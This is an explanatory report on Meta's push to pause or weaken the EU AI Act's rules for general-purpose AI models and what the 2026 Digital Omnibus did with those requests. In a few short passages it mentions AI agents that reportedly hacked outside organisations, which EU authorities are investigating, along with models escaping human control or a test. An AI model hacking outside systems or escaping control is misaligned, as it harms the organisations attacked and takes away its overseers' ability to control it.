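# Meta's support for delaying the EU AI Act, and the Digital Omnibus

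## What was the clock that industry wanted stopped in 2025?

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages over the following years. In 2025 many companies and several governments wanted the EU to postpone the remaining dates, which they called "stopping the clock". Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the Llama family of AI models, supported the idea. The Act contains two different sets of duties on separate timetables, so Meta's gain from a delay depended on which dates moved. The people who called for a pause did not all have the same duties in mind.

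### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit, or in a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I), such as a medical device. This covers a bank's credit-scoring tool but not a large language model on its own. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, run a quality management system, protect it against attack and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements.

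General-purpose AI (GPAI) models are the large models underneath many such applications. The same model may draft emails, write code and answer medical questions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that the duties for systems depend on how people use the system, while the duties for GPAI models apply whatever the model's eventual use. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model counts as GPAI if the developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of training corresponds to a small model of about a billion parameters.

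The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* comes down to four duties for every "provider", the company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market:

- It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models.
- It must give other documentation to businesses that build products on the model, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do.
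- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders opt out of data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Providers of the most capable models have additional duties. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that escape human control. Training with that much computation cost tens of millions of euros by a 2024 estimate, so only a handful of companies were in this group. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. They must also evaluate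 the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. Finally, they must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. This matters more to Meta than to most of its rivals because Meta built its position in AI by letting other people download and modify the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to write either set of documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply at all to models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that once weights are public, users can remove safeguards more easily and the developer has more trouble adding new ones, so the developer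 may need to address the risks before release.

Meta could therefore hope for less paperwork on its smaller models, but not on any model above the 10^25 threshold. Even the smaller models might not qualify, because the Commission accepts only licences that allow access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation.

The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets the original dates, and Article 111 adds another for GPAI models that were already on sale.

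| Date | What starts, under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties, for models new to the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the GPAI duties, including fines; duties for high-risk systems in Annex III areas |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025; duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

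The GPAI clock already had a good deal of slack in it. A company that broke the rules in August 2025 faced no fine for another year, though after that the fine could reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Any Llama model that Meta had put on the EU market before August 2025 belongs in the last row of the table. (An amendment in 2026 moved the high-risk dates and left the GPAI dates alone: in the current version, the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027.)

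### Why a delay looked plausible

Companies had a real grievance in 2025 because the EU was about to hold them to rules while the instructions for how to comply were late.

Providers of GPAI models were waiting for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out how they can meet their duties. Independent experts were drafting it with comments from around a thousand participants. Article 56 of the Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, so that providers would have three months to prepare before their duties began. The drafters missed that date, and companies still had no final text at the end of June.

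For high-risk systems, the missing documents were technical standards, which carry more legal weight than the Code. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, a developer that follows the official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume its system is lawful. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed in 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of their slides circulated by the Council of the European Union, gives a revised deadline of August 2026, the month the Annex III duties were to start. The bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of that year, so manufacturers might have had to certify products before the standards were available.

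The argument for delay was considerably better for high-risk systems than for GPAI models. A provider can show that it complies with the GPAI duties without using the Code, and using the Code gives no presumption of conformity. In case the Code was not finished by 2 August 2025, the legislators had allowed the Commission to issue common rules of its own, rather than postponing the duties. Still, a company that had planned to rely on the Code had lost most of its preparation time through no fault of its own, so its complaints were understandable.

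### Poland, the trade group and the letter

Before the phrase "stop the clock" was applied to the AI Act, the EU had used a mechanism of that name earlier in 2025 in a package on sustainability rules. Poland, which chaired the meetings of national ministers in the first half of the year, then consulted widely on how to simplify digital law, including at a round table with business associations. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), Poland's summary dated 2 June, lists many ideas from stakeholders. One is to reuse the mechanism for technology laws, such as the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, where "compliance tools like standards are not available". The Polish officials offered this idea for further analysis. They did not propose how long a delay should last or distinguish high-risk systems from GPAI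 models.

Ministers discussed a delay in Luxembourg on 6 June. Dariusz Standerski, the Polish minister responsible, argued for pausing certain parts of the Act, as Agence Europe reported in *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that the Czech Republic wanted two more years for some of the parts that had not yet started to apply, and that Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, replied that postponing some parts should remain an option in case the standards and specifications came too late. She also warned that talk of a delay would itself make companies less willing to apply the rules.

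Standerski was more specific a few days later in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He wanted any delay to depend on whether the standards for high-risk systems and the Code for GPAI models were ready. He recognized that delaying the GPAI duties would be difficult, because they would start in August and the Commission did not plan to propose any change to the law before the last quarter of the year. He suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take governments to court in the meantime. According to Bertuzzi, talks inside the Commission had so far dealt only with high-risk systems. Companies also help to write the technical standards, so a postponement could give them a reason to take their time.

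On 26 June, as EU heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA Europe urged leaders in its *AI Act* (2025) to postpone implementation of the EU's AI Act "until all missing elements are in place". The trade group's members include the American companies Alphabet, Apple and Meta, as Reuters noted that day. The request covered the whole Act, but the only duties the group singled out were the GPAI rules due on 2 August. The group did not say how long the delay should be, and a pause until the guidance is complete could last weeks or years, depending on how fast the experts work.

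One week later, on 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and several of her colleagues. This is the call people usually mean by "stop the clock". The signatories explicitly asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties due from August 2026 and the GPAI duties due from August 2025. They wanted the time partly to prepare and partly so that the EU could simplify the rules before they took effect.

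Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz were on the list. So were Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which develop AI models, but most of the others were users of AI, including the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Support from European companies helped the campaign. Until then, mainly large American companies had lobbied against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

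### Did Meta sign?

Meta did not sign the letter, whose signatories describe themselves as leaders of European companies. It is not among the 50 names that RCR Wireless printed in *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* soon after the letter's publication, or the 58 later listed on the initiative's website. Reports from the first days put the number at 45 or 46, so some organisations probably joined late.

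The belief that Meta signed the European executives' letter seems to come from hurried news writing. On 3 July, Reuters' *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* reported that "groups representing" companies such as Alphabet and Meta, together with European companies, had urged a delay of years. By the next day, Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* had left out the groups and reported that Alphabet and Meta themselves had asked for it. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentions a letter from Google and Meta, apparently the same one that the European executives had signed. The request for a delay of years came from the European letter, since CCIA Europe had not said how long the delay should be.

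Meta's own account fits the list of names better than these reports do. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, referred to the letter in a LinkedIn post, which TheFly reproduced in *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. He wrote, "We share concerns raised by these businesses", which suggests that Meta was not one of the signatories. Kaplan wrongly counted Bosch, Siemens and SAP among them. None of the three is on either list, though Siemens Energy, a separate company, is. According to Techzine, the chief executive of Siemens had refused to sign because he thought the request too weak.

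Meta took part only indirectly in the calls for a delay in June and early July. It belonged to a trade group that wanted an open-ended pause, and two weeks after the European letter, Meta endorsed the signatories' concerns.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission responded on 4 July, one day after the letter. At its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". His reason was that the European Parliament and the national governments had written the dates into the Act, and the Commission's job was to enforce it.

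Regnier's refusal was narrower than it sounded, because he was describing the law as it stood, and the Commission can always propose to change a law. He said a "simplification omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, was coming later in the year. He was also willing to discuss when companies that signed the Code would have to start following it. When a journalist reminded him that Virkkunen had promised a decision by August on stopping the clock, he did not dispute this. Another spokesperson said of the omnibus that "all options remain open", according to a report by the news site Euractiv relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

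Changing the dates required a proposal from the Commission and then the agreement of both the Parliament and the national governments. There was plenty of time to do this for high-risk systems, with thirteen months to go, but almost none for GPAI models, with only four weeks left.

The main excuse for delaying the GPAI duties also disappeared within days. The Commission received the final Code on 10 July, according to the law firm King & Spalding, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the governments then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance, according to a Commission release that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

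The GPAI duties started on 2 August 2025, as scheduled in the original Act. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would assume good faith from companies that had signed the Code but did not keep every commitment at once, and would help them. Meta had already announced that it would not sign, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), so it would have to show in some other way that its new models complied.

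## What did Meta ask for, and do its reasons hold up?

Meta asked the EU to drop its rules for GPAI models, with a pause as the first step. It reached that position through one public statement and three papers between July 2025 and March 2026, starting with its rejection of the Code of Practice. Other companies' best argument for a delay was that the Code and the standards were late, but this mattered little to Meta's case against the GPAI rules.

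### From refusing the Code to removing the rules

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission received the final Code, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign it. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not name any. He also repeated the European companies' complaint that overreach would "throttle" the development of frontier models (the most capable ones) in Europe.

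Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Mistral had also signed the European letter asking for a two-year delay, so a company could want more time and still accept the Code. Kroet noted that companies that refused to sign, as Meta did, could expect more inspections.

Meta (2025) went much further on 14 October, in its answer to the Commission's call for evidence on the coming Digital Omnibus. It asked the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act "so that it may be reformed", with no end date. The main reform it proposed was deleting Chapter V, which contains the GPAI duties. It also wanted narrower high-risk categories that would clearly exclude translation tools, scheduling assistants and job applicants' grammar checkers. It asked for the rules on high-risk systems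 to be suspended until the standards and guidance were in place. For GPAI models, it wrote that guidance could not solve the "structural problems", so no version of the Code would have satisfied it.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal, published on 19 November, would postpone the high-risk duties but leave the GPAI dates unchanged. National governments also had to agree to the change. In December, Meta responded by sending Estonia's justice ministry a set of draft amendments, *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). Meta now asked that the Commission be unable to fine GPAI providers before 2 August 2028, two years later than planned.

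Meta wanted the same date for all high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Meta objected that companies cannot plan around a date that depends on a future decision. The complaint was reasonable, and the adopted law uses the Commission's two final deadlines as fixed dates, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) confirms. Meta's single date would have given Annex III systems eight more months.

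The paper is inconsistent about Article 50, which sets out the Act's transparency duties. Companies have to tell people when a chatbot is talking to them, and AI-generated images, video and audio need labels and machine-readable marks. The Commission had proposed to give providers of generative systems on the market by 2 August 2026 another six months, until 2 February 2027, to add the machine-readable marks. Meta wanted the grace period to cover the whole article, but gave three end dates: 2 February 2028 in its draft amendment, February 2027 in one paragraph of its justification and 2 August 2028 in another. It also argued that newer systems should have the extra time, yet its draft covered only those on the market before August 2026. One of its reasons was that there was no agreed code yet for labelling and watermarking. By the end of July 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed a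 code on the transparency duties, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Meta supported the Commission's plan to have the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervise AI built into very large online platforms, and wanted the plan to cover the platforms' internal AI tools too. It asked that regulators be legally required to promote innovation and report on this every year. It opposed gentler treatment of mid-sized companies when authorities set penalties, arguing that a developer's size does not determine how risky its system is.

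Meta asked for less on GPAI models in December than in October, probably for a legal reason. It cited a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that legislators may amend a proposal as long as they keep its essential purpose. The Omnibus already changed dates in the Act, so legislators could add another date change, but deleting a whole chapter would have been much harder to justify under that test.

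On 11 March, Meta (2026) returned to the larger request in its response to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. It welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but called for a "comprehensive pause" on the Act, again with no end date. It also asked the EU to "reconsider" the GPAI chapter and let existing EU law govern the underlying technology. "Reconsider" is softer than "remove", but if other laws governed the models, the chapter would have little left to cover. Meta does not appear to have changed its position since.

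### What the amendment on fines would have done

Under Article 113 of the Act, the duties in Chapter V for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models applied from 2 August 2025, and the fines in Article 101 a year later. Meta's draft adds that Article 101 "shall apply from 2 Aug 2028" and changes no other GPAI date. The duties would therefore have continued, including the duty to test the most capable models and report serious incidents. Yet Meta's justification asks for "a grace period for the GPAIM regime", as if the duties themselves would stop.

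Most of the Commission's powers would have started in August 2026 anyway, because Meta's amendment does not change the part of the Act that contains them. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and runs an online guide to the Act, these powers let the Commission demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

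Without Article 101, the Commission could not have backed these powers with fines. The article allows fines for breaking the GPAI duties, and also for ignoring an information request, refusing access to a model or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred tool and formal powers as the fallback. Companies have less reason to cooperate in a dialogue if they cannot be fined for refusing the formal request that follows.

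Suppose that Meta put one model on the EU market in April 2025 and another on 2 January 2026. These are the dates for each under the law and under Meta's various requests:

| Version | Model of April 2025 | Model of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, before and after the Omnibus | Duties and fines from 2 August 2027 | Duties from release, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Meta's December amendment, as drafted | Duties from 2 August 2027, fines from 2 August 2028 | Duties from release, fines from 2 August 2028 |
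| A grace period for the whole GPAI regime, as in Meta's justification | Duties and fines from 2 August 2028 | Duties suspended, then duties and fines from 2 August 2028 |
| No Chapter V, as Meta asked in October | No GPAI duties or fines | No GPAI duties or fines |

The drafted amendment would have helped the newer model most. Meta could have offered it for 31 months without risking a fine, instead of seven. The older model would have gained one year. It is unclear from the draft whether the Commission could have imposed fines in late 2028 for breaches in earlier years. But the power to fine started on schedule, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

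### Uses or models?

Meta's basic objection to the GPAI rules is that AI does harm through how people use it, so the law should regulate uses. The Act originally did this. Legislators added the GPAI rules late in the negotiations, after the Commission had closed its impact assessment, and Meta complains that they did so without analysing the cost. The Act now places one set of duties on the developer of a model and another on the company that builds a system on it. Meta thinks this wastes effort and blurs responsibility, particularly as data protection, consumer, competition and product safety laws already apply to AI.

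In its March paper, Meta complained that the impact assessment dated from 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. This history helps Meta less than it seems to, because if the original design was older than the technology, legislators had good reason to add to it.

Regulating only uses also creates a practical problem. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model often cannot find out how the developer trained the model, and national authorities can have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute explains that when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office has to supply that information. The AI Office would have much less to supply if developers had no duties of their own.

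A model can also do damage before any customer uses it. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A law that regulates how AI is used would do little about a model that escapes from a test. Even the current Act may not cover such cases, since its GPAI duties depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market.

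### Computing power and missing standards

Meta has a stronger case when it criticises the threshold of 10^25 computing operations. A small model trained for influence operations may be more harmful than a huge one for translation. Meta cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and Stanford's S1 as evidence that developers can come close to the best models' reasoning at a fraction of the training cost. It adds that there is no common method for counting operations, and that a developer who builds on another company's model may not know how much computation went into it.

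So the threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but it only determines who has to assess the risks, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption, and a scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Measurement is a smaller problem than Meta suggests. Meta notes that the AI Office tolerates an error of 30%, but that leaves the result in doubt only for models with estimates between about 0.7 and 1.3 times the threshold. If efficient models are becoming as dangerous as large ones, the EU needs better criteria for choosing which models to examine, but deleting the chapter would leave the efficient models unexamined too.

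The complaint about standards is also partly right. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and Meta objects that no such protocols exist. It cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the view that no single benchmark captures systemic risk. The Act also asks for "adequate" cybersecurity without defining the term, and for "up-to-date" documentation without specifying which changes require an update. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that generally favours such rules, agreed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #59* that the safety requirements were ambiguous.

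The Code was supposed to deal with this ambiguity. Under its safety chapter, a company identifies a model's possible systemic risks, analyses each one, for example by testing, and decides whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead. Four areas need special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company may use other methods if it shows they are at least as safe. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Code formalises some things developers already did, such as publishing their safety policies.

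The Code still does not include an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous, because researchers have not developed one. But Meta asks for flexible rules that focus on outcomes while also objecting that the present rules do not specify exactly what to do, and these demands are hard to combine. Meta rejected the Code, which was a compromise between flexibility and precision.

### The price of compliance

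Meta estimates that complying with the GPAI rules would take millions of euros per model release and tens of full-time technical staff. It says developers would have to build special systems to log their computation, audit training data too varied to audit fully, and keep revising their paperwork. Meta argues that none of this stops an attacker from misusing a model, and that the engineers doing it could be working on real safety measures. It calls the result "compliance without safety". It also fears that the public summary of training data will reveal trade secrets.

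The figures are Meta's own, and it does not break them down. Even if they are right, they are small for a company of its size. According to the Center for AI Safety, Meta had raised its 2025 capital spending forecast to $72 billion, so ten million euros per model would be well under a thousandth of one year's investment. The cost would be harder for a small developer to afford, but the expensive duties begin above the systemic-risk threshold, and small developers rarely train models that exceed it.

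Documentation does not make a model safer on its own, but it lets outsiders check what the developer did. The Commission evaluates a model for compliance when the information it has received is insufficient, so good records can spare a company a more intrusive inspection. Other GPAI duties, the copyright policy and the training summary, serve authors and publishers and have nothing to do with safety. Meta also objects that the copyright policy has to follow EU law even if the company trained the model elsewhere. It argues that copyright is territorial, so American law should govern training in America. The EU would answer that it is setting a condition for selling the model in Europe.

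Meta also connects the Act to Europe's weakness in AI. It notes in its March paper that the EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States 74%. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, doubt that the Act explains much of this lag, because many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. Their report, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, points instead to fragmented capital markets, energy costs and access to computing power and data.

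Meta's own examples are also weak evidence about Chapter V, though they may be good arguments for changing other laws. Meta writes that regulatory uncertainty delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months, but the assistant arrived in March 2025, five months before the GPAI duties began. Its dispute over training AI on users' public posts was about data protection.

Meta's interest is most obvious in open-source development. It argues that open-source developers build on each other's models and cannot trace the data and computation behind every component. It writes that systems for doing so do not exist yet and might cost millions. Such fixed costs would fall hardest on small teams.

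This is truer of a small company that adapts Llama than of Meta, which has the records of its own training runs. The open-source exemption can already spare such a company the documentation. Meta does lose the exemption for models above the threshold. But a recall order from the Commission is of little use once people have downloaded the weights, so checks before release matter more for open models.

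### Have the risks materialised?

In October 2025 Meta wrote that the systemic risks behind the GPAI rules "have not materialised". That was defensible at the time if Meta meant large-scale harm. It was a weaker argument for removing the rules, because they are meant to make developers look for such risks before they cause a disaster.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the argument further. AI agents hacked real organisations, as Euronews reported in October. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but a regulator needs to be able to investigate such early warnings. Under Meta's December amendment, the Commission could have demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic but could not have fined them for refusing. If the EU had deleted Chapter V, the Commission would have had no GPAI duties to enforce.

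## How much of what Meta wanted did the Digital Omnibus deliver?

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more, but it left the GPAI rules, Meta's main target, on their original dates. Meta also got the centralised supervision it favoured, along with strong new powers for the supervisor. On several smaller points legislators moved away from Meta's position, for example by shortening the extra time the Commission had offered for marking AI-generated content.

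### Why the Commission changed course

In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the Act as it stood, but said a package of amendments was coming. On 16 September it opened a call for evidence on simplifying EU rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. MLex's *Call for feedback opens on streamlining EU rules on data, cybersecurity, AI* (2025) reports that Virkkunen wanted to reduce paperwork and overlap without lowering online safety standards. IAPP's *AI Act, ePrivacy Directive included in European Commission's consultation on digital simplification* reports that the Commission's stated goal for the AI Act was only to "ensure the optimal application" of its rules.

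In the same month, Mario Draghi gave the idea of a delay more weight by calling for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had written an influential report for the Commission in 2024 on Europe's weak competitiveness. Meta cites him at the start of its October submission, but it went well beyond his proposal by asking to pause the whole Act.

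A partial delay already looked likely when Meta filed its request for a general pause on 14 October, the last day for submissions. While the call for evidence was still open, JD Supra's *Digital Omnibus* mentioned reports that the Commission was preparing to pause only parts of the Act.

National governments were also pressing for change. Meta's submission names Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia as countries that wanted simpler AI rules. In the same month, twenty governments signed a letter asking for a review of all EU legislation to find "superfluous, excessive, or unbalanced" rules, and Meta later cited the letter. Neither the submission nor the letter shows that these governments wanted to suspend the GPAI duties.

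President Donald Trump also applied pressure in August 2025, when he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The threat covered digital rules in general, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the change in the AI Act. The rules that most directly affect American model developers were not delayed.

In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules to missing standards and guidance, and to governments' delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce those rules. This reasoning did not apply to GPAI models, because the Code of Practice was finished and the AI Office already existed.

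### From a moving date to fixed ones

The Commission published two proposals on 19 November 2025. One would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend data protection and other digital laws, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* explains.

The first proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's confirmation that enough support was available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, this support could be official standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines.

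If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, a company selling hiring software would have had to comply from 1 July 2027, and a maker of medical devices from 1 January 2028. If the Commission had waited until autumn 2027, the final deadlines would have applied instead. The idea was sensible, since no company would have had to comply long before the standards existed, and none could have put off complying until long after. But a company might have learned its real deadline only six months in advance.

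In March 2026, the European Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to turn the two final deadlines into fixed starting dates, according to Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45.

Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 7 May. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about the products in Annex I. The main change to the treatment of those products is that machinery now falls under its own safety law instead of directly under most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

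Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, although only 12 more members voted against. The governments approved it on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

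The two members who had steered the law through Parliament described it differently in the Parliament's press release. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, came closer to the text when he spoke of extending certain timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products. Because the new dates are fixed, if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to change the law a second time.

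For some products, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Legislators clarified that selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company can therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 for the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

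### Meta's requests and the final text

The table compares Meta's requests from October and December 2025 with the Commission's proposal and with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the law as adopted.

| Subject | Meta's request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties | Pause the whole Act, then delete the duties | No change of dates | No change of dates |
| Fines for GPAI providers | None before 2 August 2028 | From 2 August 2026, as planned | From 2 August 2026, as planned |
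| High-risk duties | 2 August 2028 for all systems | 6 or 12 months after confirmation; at the latest 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 50 (transparency) | Extra time for the whole article, until 2 February 2028 in the draft amendment | Extra time only for existing systems to add machine-readable marks, until 2 February 2027 | The same, but only until 2 December 2026 |
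| Supervision by the AI Office | Accept the proposal, and add platforms' internal AI tools | AI in very large platforms, and most systems built on the provider's own GPAI model | Much the same, with more exceptions; also covers models from the same corporate group; no special mention of internal tools |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Keep the Commission's text | Allowed for all AI systems and models where "necessary and proportionate" | Allowed for all AI systems and models, but only where "strictly necessary" |
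| Duty on regulators to promote innovation | Yes, with annual reports | None | None |
| Lighter treatment of mid-sized firms | Opposed | Yes | Yes, including a lower limit on most fines |

Legislators clearly adopted only one of the changes Meta asked them to make to the proposal, which was to set fixed dates for high-risk systems. They chose the Commission's final deadlines rather than the single date Meta wanted. Most of Meta's other gains were already in the proposal.

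The Omnibus barely changes the GPAI chapter and leaves Article 101, on fines, unchanged. Under the one amendment to the chapter, the Commission will now publish an assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, and can no longer give a code general validity through a formal legal act. This makes little difference to Meta, which did not sign the Code.

Elsewhere in the Act, legislators made the rules for model developers slightly stricter. The supplier of anything used in a high-risk system and the system's provider must agree in writing on what information and technical help the provider will get. The amended text explicitly includes AI models, and authorities can fine companies that break this rule. Open-source developers are generally exempt unless they supply a GPAI model. The rule could affect Meta when another company builds a high-risk product on Llama, but it won't apply until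 the other high-risk duties do.

Meta did worst on Article 50. It wanted an extra 18 months for all the transparency duties, but the Omnibus gave existing systems four extra months for just one, the duty to mark AI-generated content. Parliament's committees had wanted to allow only three months. Providers of new systems have had to mark this content since 2 August 2026, and the extension for older systems ended on 2 December.

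On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems designed for this purpose, and general image generators if users can easily produce such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Digital Omnibus therefore gave Meta and every other company that offers an image generator in the EU a new obligation.

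Meta got more of what it wanted on supervision. The AI Office, instead of national authorities, now supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform, such as Facebook or Instagram, and most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. Meta also wanted the law to mention internal tools. It doesn't, but its general wording covers many of them. For example, the AI Office would supervise a tool for screening job applicants if Meta built it on one of its own models, but a national authority would supervise it if Meta built it on another company's model and kept it separate from its platforms.

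With one supervisor, Meta doesn't have to deal with different interpretations in 27 countries. Supervision of the AI in its platforms will start from the risk assessments and audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires. According to the preamble, authorities may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

But the AI Office also has considerable powers over these systems. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff, order it to give access to an AI system, and impose fines. If a company still does not cooperate, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Meta had asked for a new Article 75a that would oblige the AI Office to promote innovation and economic growth, but the Article 75a in the adopted law contains the inspection powers instead.

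The rule on sensitive data, such as information about people's health or ethnic origin, is close to what Meta wanted. Companies may use this data to find and correct bias in any AI system or model, not only in high-risk ones. But the conditions are strict. A company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It cannot pass the sensitive data on, and it must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

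Legislators also rejected Meta's argument that a developer's size should not affect its treatment. The Act already made allowances for small firms, and many of these allowances now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees. For most offences, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while for a company like Meta it is the higher.

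Finally, the Omnibus partly delivered the narrower high-risk categories Meta wanted. An AI feature in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. A product is also no longer high-risk just because it needs an outside check for radio interference, which could help makers of wireless devices such as Meta's AI glasses. But the Omnibus left the list of sensitive uses in Annex III unchanged, without the explicit exclusions Meta had requested for scheduling assistants and job applicants' grammar checkers.

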